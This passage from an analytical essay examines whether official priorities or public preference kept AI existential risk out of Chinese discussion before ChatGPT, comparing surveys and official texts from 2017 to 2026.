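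The public and the press also influenced the government. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, credits face-swapping apps, investigative journalism and companies' own policy ideas with shaping the rules. If reporters could put the treatment of delivery riders on the official agenda, public discussion did not simply follow the state's priorities.

### Official language from 2021 to 2026

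If official priorities kept existential risk out of discussion, the subject should have become more common when those priorities changed. Sheehan traces the change in official language:

- September 2021: An expert committee of the science ministry issues ethical norms for AI, one of which includes keeping AI "always under human control". The norms are not binding.
- October 2023: Xi introduces the Global AI Governance Initiative, which contains nearly the same phrase and gives it the top leadership's approval.
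- November 2023: A vice minister attends the British summit on AI safety, and China signs a declaration on the risks of the most advanced systems. Sheehan notes that China also wanted to avoid exclusion from international rule-making.
- July 2024: The party's leaders call for a system to oversee AI safety, in a passage that also covers food, drugs, biological hazards and disaster relief.

Official texts kept using the old language alongside the new. An official guide to the July 2024 decision mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, which are three of the four risks on the 2017 list. Soon afterwards, a *People's Daily* op-ed called for research into "frontier safety technology" and into keeping large general-purpose models controllable. There, "controllable" does seem to describe how the systems themselves behave.

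Xi spoke at a second Politburo session on AI in April 2025, and CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) contains a translation of the official account. He said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, all of which are missing from the 2018 account. But he still spent most of the speech on winning superiority in AI, and he wanted chips and software under China's own control.

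The clearest warning in the party press came later, when *People's Daily* commentator Peng Fei interviewed Zeng Yi, the leading author of the Beijing AI Principles. *China Daily* published excerpts in English as *Superintelligence development* on 12 February 2026. Zeng said even small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could have "catastrophic consequences". He doubted that current training methods would work on such a system, and thought it better to slow down than to risk an irreversible situation.

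The interview shows that warnings about superintelligence can appear while AI remains a national priority. That priority already existed in 2017 and Xi repeated it in 2025, so it cannot by itself explain why official media said so little about the danger in 2017 and more in 2025. Zeng's warning was also easy for officials to accept. He criticised a global arms race, praised China's governance initiative and named no Chinese project that should stop. China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own.

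### ChatGPT arrived at the same time

These later events are a poor test of the explanation because of ChatGPT. If a researcher found that Chinese articles on existential risk had tripled in 2023, outlets might have been following a new official line. But ChatGPT also gave journalists a famous product to write about and weakened the usual reply to warnings, that strong AI was a long way off. Coverage would be likely to rise whether official priorities, censorship or lack of interest had kept it low before.

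The order of events counts somewhat against the view that officials steered the discussion. Senior scientists were speaking more often about extreme risks in the first half of 2023, months before Xi's initiative, and Sheehan thinks their warnings helped to produce the stronger official statements. But this evidence is only about elite scientists, and newspapers may still have waited for an official signal.

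Counting warnings by week or month would be more informative than comparing years. Hung dates the Global AI Governance Initiative to 18 October 2023, almost 11 months after ChatGPT's release. If warnings increased in party newspapers just after that date, but not on independent WeChat accounts, official steering would be a plausible cause. If they increased on both in early 2023, ChatGPT would be the more likely cause. Neither result would prove that official priorities had limited discussion of the subject in 2018, because an official signal can make a subject popular even if nothing suppressed it before.

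The norms of September 2021 are a cleaner test because they came out 14 months before ChatGPT. If official language drove coverage, articles about keeping AI under human control should have become more common in those months. Zhu and Zhong found that the *People's Daily* website remained mainly promotional in this period, which gives no sign of such an increase but doesn't rule out a small one. Non-binding norms from a ministry's committee were also a much weaker signal to editors than a speech by Xi.

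## Public preference as the explanation

Chinese readers may have had so little interest in existential risk that officials had no need to suppress it or drown it out. The argument for this explanation has four steps:

1. People pay most attention to harms that are near in time, familiar and likely to affect them personally.
2. Before 2023, losing a job or having a face scanned was a harm of this kind, and extinction caused by AI was not.
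3. People in China were unusually optimistic about technology, so they had less reason than others to look for remote dangers.
4. Existential risk therefore drew little interest, even where nobody stood in its way.

The first two steps apply in any country, so they would make the subject minor in the United States too, as it was. If the subject was rarer in China, only the third step could explain the difference.

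### Near and personal harms

A national online survey of 738 people from November 2017 supports the first step. Personal relevance, meaning how strongly people agreed that AI would affect their own safety, life and work, was the best predictor of how risky they thought AI was. After allowing for other factors, people one standard deviation higher on relevance were 0.53 standard deviations higher on perceived risk. Some of this link is built into the measure, because saying that AI will affect your safety is close to saying that it is risky.

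Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Cognition and Empowerment*, compared two Chinese Academy of Social Sciences surveys of urban internet users, one of 4,000 people in July 2019 and one of 5,000 in July 2023. In the second survey, 49.4% had paid attention to news about fraudsters using AI, a higher share than for any other recent AI story. Two months earlier, police had publicised a case in Fuzhou in which a businessman lost 4.3 million yuan to such a fraud in ten minutes. Yang and Zhang conclude that people follow AI news according to its personal relevance, but the police publicity must also have drawn attention to the fraud stories.

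Public priorities look similar outside China. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude surveys from many countries, finds that concern centres on job loss, privacy and loss of control, and that fewer people fear existential risk. The concern about loss of control complicates the public-preference explanation, but the phrase is broad and might also describe being unable to turn off a device's tracking.

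### How optimistic people were

The main international statistic from before ChatGPT comes from the 2019 World Risk Poll, which included more than 3,700 face-to-face interviews in China. Interviewers asked about the development over the next twenty years of "intelligent machines or robots that can think and make decisions". Only 9% of Chinese respondents thought this would mostly cause harm, and enthusiasm was highest in China, according to the poll's report.

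Jeffrey Ding was sceptical of this conclusion in ChinAI. About 20% of the Chinese respondents answered "don't know", while very few Americans did, and willingness to give that answer varies between cultures. Excluding those respondents raises the 9% to about 11%, which is still low. The poll also left out Xinjiang and Tibet, where about 5% of the population lives.

The wording is a bigger problem for existential risk. Because the question said "mostly", respondents had to weigh benefits against harms, and a person who expected great benefits and a small chance of catastrophe had no reason to choose harm. The question also covered only the twenty years to 2039, so anyone who expected dangerous machines later than that could leave them out of the answer.

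A later poll, in which respondents also weighed AI's benefits against its drawbacks, had a similar result. In January 2022, Ipsos found that 78% of Chinese respondents thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans, as Corvino and Li report in *Survey* (2024).

The 738 respondents in November 2017 rated the benefits and risks of AI separately on a scale from 1 to 5. Perceived benefit averaged 3.90 and perceived risk 3.22. Two of the four risk statements were close to existential risk: that AI would threaten human society, and that it would challenge society's continuity. The other two were that AI would affect future generations and that it would change living standards, and an enthusiast could easily agree with both. Because the average combines all four, it does not show how many people feared for humanity's survival. But it is slightly above the midpoint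 of 3, which suggests that the public saw some danger.

The gap with the United States is smaller or reversed on other poll questions. Ding cites a poll in which 77% of Americans were positive about AI's effect on life and work over the next ten years. In another poll he cites, only 17% of Chinese respondents supported private companies' use of face recognition, compared with 30% of Americans. People in China seem to have been optimistic about AI in general but less so about particular uses.

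### The survey on strong AI

In Zeng and Sun's *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, most respondents accepted the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe, which suggests that optimism had not kept people from taking the risk seriously. The survey ran from 18 May to 14 July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and collected 1,032 valid replies.

Of the respondents, 68.41% thought strong AI would pose an existential risk to humanity, and 77.13% thought people should develop it. Many must have held both views. If everyone had answered both questions, the smallest possible overlap would be:

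68.41% + 77.13% − 100% = 45.54%

Roughly half of the respondents wanted a technology that they considered a threat to human existence, though the share is uncertain because they could skip questions. They expected it to raise productivity and make life more convenient, and about 69% thought it could coexist harmoniously with people.

They also thought strong AI was a long way off. The most popular date was 2050, and the second most popular was "after 2120". Zeng and Sun added up everyone who chose any date, including "after 2120", and got 89.08%. Corvino and Li misread this total and write that around 90% expected strong AI only after 2120.

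The sample was far from representative of China's population. Zeng and Sun put the questionnaire online and shared it through WeChat and groups of friends. They also recruited 63 distinguished experts through professional bodies such as the China Computer Federation. About 29% of respondents worked in AI, 27% in other natural sciences, 5% in the humanities and social sciences, and 38% in other occupations. People who already cared about strong AI were probably more likely to fill in the questionnaire, which could have raised the 68.41% figure. But respondents who worked in AI were less likely than the rest to see an existential risk, so their large share of the sample may have lowered it.

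Zeng and Sun also asked an open question, "What risks do you think Strong AI poses?" Respondents named uncontrollability most often, and some went on to mention the destruction of humanity. Unemployment and inequality were also prominent. Zeng and Sun give no counts, and they write that "most" participants were concerned about unemployment, so uncontrollability may not have led by much.

This is still weak evidence of salience, because the wording of the question suggested the subject. Respondents were asked to imagine a machine at least as capable as they were in every way, and one of the first things that comes to mind is that such a machine might not obey. The same people might have complained about face recognition if they had been asked about AI in their own lives. The CCTV and Tencent survey that Soo reported in 2018 covered AI more generally. About half of its respondents thought AI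 was already affecting their work, and about a third saw it as a threat to their jobs, less than half the share who saw it as a threat to their privacy.

### How people can worry about something and not mention it

Zeng and Sun's 68.41% can be consistent with the text studies, in which extinction was a minor subject, because the survey measured prompted concern and the text studies are closer to measuring salience. Suppose 1,000 people all rate the danger of extinction at 6 out of 10 and the danger to their privacy at 8. All of them may say yes if a survey asks whether AI could threaten humanity, but none will mention extinction if each writes one post about their biggest worry.

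Real surveys show traces of this pattern. Many of Guangdong's factory workers thought a machine might take their job, yet they did not mention unemployment unless asked. In Yang and Zhang's comparison, self-reported attention to AI fell from 67.5 to 59.8 points out of 100 between 2019 and 2023, while agreement with "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points. Neither case is about extinction, but both show that how much attention people pay to an issue is a poor measure of how much it worries them.

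Optimism and worry can also appear in the same survey. In KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), only 10% of Chinese respondents believed that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but 67% were concerned about negative outcomes.

People may express concern about a danger when asked but rarely think of it otherwise, so the survey answers and the public silence do not contradict each other. This does not prove that preference caused the silence. Self-censorship would produce the same combination, because people afraid to write about a danger might still tick a box about it in an anonymous survey. A better test would be to ask a broad sample an anonymous open question about AI in general. Lack of interest would be the better explanation if hardly anyone mentioned extinction, but if many people did, something must have kept the subject out of print. None of these surveys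 asked such a question before 2023.

### "Artificial stupidity"

A popular joke suggests that takeover seemed remote partly because AI seemed stupid. The Chinese for artificial intelligence is *rengong zhineng* (人工智能). Changing the last character gives *rengong zhizhang* (人工智障), literally "artificial intellectual disability" and often translated as "artificial stupidity". Ding noticed in 2021 that the phrase was becoming more common in Chinese media. Even CCTV used it, in a post saying that people wanted AI, not *rengong zhizhang*.

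The humour blogger whom Ding translated built an article around the joke, and one copy on WeChat had over 100,000 views. In one picture, a roadside screen for shaming lawbreakers had picked out a face in a bus advertisement. Another showed a school's new face-recognition system classing a dog as a stranger, with a caption saying that this stranger would never be allowed in.

People whose main experience of AI was of this sort had little reason to fear that it would outwit them. This fits the growth in discussion of AI safety after ChatGPT appeared.

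But the joke was about the products of 2021, and someone who laughed at them could still worry about the machines of 2050. Some of the laughter was also aimed at surveillance, and joking about a camera's mistakes may have been a safer way to complain about being watched. The joke is therefore consistent with the preference explanation, but it is not strong evidence for it.

### Elite students in 2024

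Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. They recruited respondents through online forums open only to current students and paid each one between 3 and 20 yuan. Four-fifths agreed that AI would do more good than harm.

When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Only 17.32% agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 63.71% disagreed. But when they ranked their concerns about AI, existential risk came third overall, after surveillance and misinformation, and second by number of first choices.

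These results are compatible because they compare different things. A student might think AI much less likely than nuclear war to end humanity, and still consider that small chance one of the worst things about AI. The ranking of AI concerns supports the claim that near harms come first, since 26.64% chose surveillance as their top concern. But existential risk ranked above wealth inequality, political tension and bias, which are all closer to daily life. The list Corvino and Li report did not include job loss. If it had, existential risk might have come fourth, or job loss might have ranked surprisingly low.

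The 17.32% is harder to reconcile with Zeng and Sun's 68.41%. A third poll makes the range look even stranger. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) describes a March 2024 survey by The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, from a month before the student survey.

| Survey | Respondents | What they agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Sun, 2021 | 1,032, many of them scientists | Strong AI poses an existential risk | 68.41% |
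| The Paper, March 2024 | Over two-thirds under 35 | AI's continued development might lead to loss of control | 63% |
| Corvino and Li, April 2024 | 1,028 elite students | AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.32% |

Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much between March and April 2024, so the difference more plausibly comes from how the questions were worded. Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI, so respondents could call it dangerous even if they thought it would never exist. The Paper asked only whether something *might* happen, and Zhou and colleagues note that what it meant by "loss of control" is unclear. Corvino and Li asked how worried students were but report the answers as agreement, so the 17.32% may measure either worry or belief. Only half of their students thought AI would ever be more intelligent than people, which also limited how many could fear it for that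 reason.

All three figures measure concern that people expressed when asked, and none comes from a representative sample. Zhou and colleagues cautiously conclude that the Chinese public seemed to think advanced AI could cause extinction but that people could control the risk. That belief would be enough for the preference explanation, because someone who thinks a danger is real but manageable has little reason to write about it.

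Americans gave a similar ranking. Corvino and Li took their question about extinction almost word for word from a 2023 survey of American adults, in which AI also came last. Whatever makes people rank AI below nuclear war does not seem specific to China.

### Do people fear for their jobs?

The argument also depends on people having cared about the near harms. A 2026 survey by University College London casts doubt on this for job loss, because under 10% of respondents feared for their jobs. Sixth Tone's *Young Chinese Have Almost No Concerns About AI, Survey Finds* similarly describes a survey in which young people were mostly interested in how to make money from generative AI.

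Other surveys contradict this. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reports that about half of the internet users surveyed in China agreed that AI might replace their jobs, roughly the same share as in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* cites a 2025 *People's Daily* report in which 71.59% of young respondents were worried about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology". It also cites a Tencent survey of more than 3,000 internet users, in which nearly 80% of those interviewed feared that AI would devalue their skills.

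Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the questions. Agreeing that AI *might* replace a job is easier than saying one is afraid of it. The *People's Daily* item combines two worries, so a graduate who couldn't find a good job for reasons unrelated to AI would also have said yes. In Yang and Zhang's 2023 survey, agreement with "I worry AI may replace my job" averaged about 45 out of 100. That is below the midpoint, but an average near the middle can result from many people being very worried and many not being worried at all.

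These figures can't be applied to the years before 2023, when office workers had much less reason to see AI as a competitor. But if the University College London figure is right even for 2026, personal fear of unemployment is unlikely to have dominated discussion in 2018, which weakens one version of the preference argument. People may have discussed jobs then because the subject was familiar and easy to argue about, or because it affected others.

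### Did the state shape these preferences?

One objection is that public preference is not an independent cause. People form their views partly from the media, and the party controls much of what Chinese media publish. If official promotion made people optimistic, the preference explanation is an indirect form of the official-priorities explanation.

Official media promote optimism about AI, partly by publicising polls that show it. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) reports a poll in which most Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and suggests practical benefits and stronger legal safeguards as reasons. Sinification's *China's AI Jobs Problem* describes a *People's Daily* series that presented data labelling and training industrial robots as exciting new jobs, while many Chinese economists feared that AI would destroy jobs faster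 than new ones appeared.

The November 2017 survey is a rough test of whether such coverage worked. People who more often used television or WeChat to follow AI saw greater benefits in it, while those who more often used newspapers saw smaller benefits, possibly because newspaper articles encourage more critical reading. Television and WeChat users were also more supportive of AI policies, but this is an ambiguous sign of enthusiasm because the policies included an international treaty to manage AI's development.

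The survey found no significant link between perceived risk and use of any of the four media it covered. Media use explained only 3.7% of the differences in perceived benefit beyond what other factors explained. These are correlations, so people who already liked AI may have sought out programmes about it. The survey could only compare heavy users with light ones. If every outlet ignored extinction, neither group would have heard about it from the media, and the survey would show no difference between them.

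One finding supports the objection. Among people who thought AI had little to do with their own lives, those who watched more television about it rated its benefits at 3.93, compared with 3.63 for those who watched less. Among people who considered AI personally relevant, the difference was only 0.05. Media may therefore have the most influence on subjects that people have not experienced themselves, which include superintelligence.

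Qian, in *China’s AI optimism isn’t what it seems*, traces the optimism to layoffs in the state sector, where over 24 million workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999 under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". She argues that people learned to treat such upheavals as inevitable and to respond in the only way they thought permissible, so their fear can look like enthusiasm from outside. If she is right, some favourable poll answers express resignation. Her evidence is about work, though, and adapting as people did to layoffs would not protect them from extinction.

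The objection is right that preferences were not independent of the state, but it would be wrong to treat them as the state's creation. In a survey that the state broadcaster helped to run, three-quarters of respondents saw a threat to their privacy. Worry about AI's harms rose between 2019 and 2023 despite years of state promotion of AI. Most of Zeng and Sun's respondents saw an existential risk in strong AI when official media hardly mentioned one, well before official language began to change in 2023.

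These examples all concern what people believed when asked. Media may have more influence over which subjects come to mind than over beliefs. A newspaper that never mentions extinction can keep it out of conversation without persuading anyone that it is impossible. The surveys cannot show whether subjects come to mind because of public preference or official promotion. Researchers could learn more by putting the same open question to Chinese speakers in places with different media, such as Singapore, and to people in mainland China who regularly read foreign news. The comparison would need to account for how those readers differ from their neighbours in education and interests.
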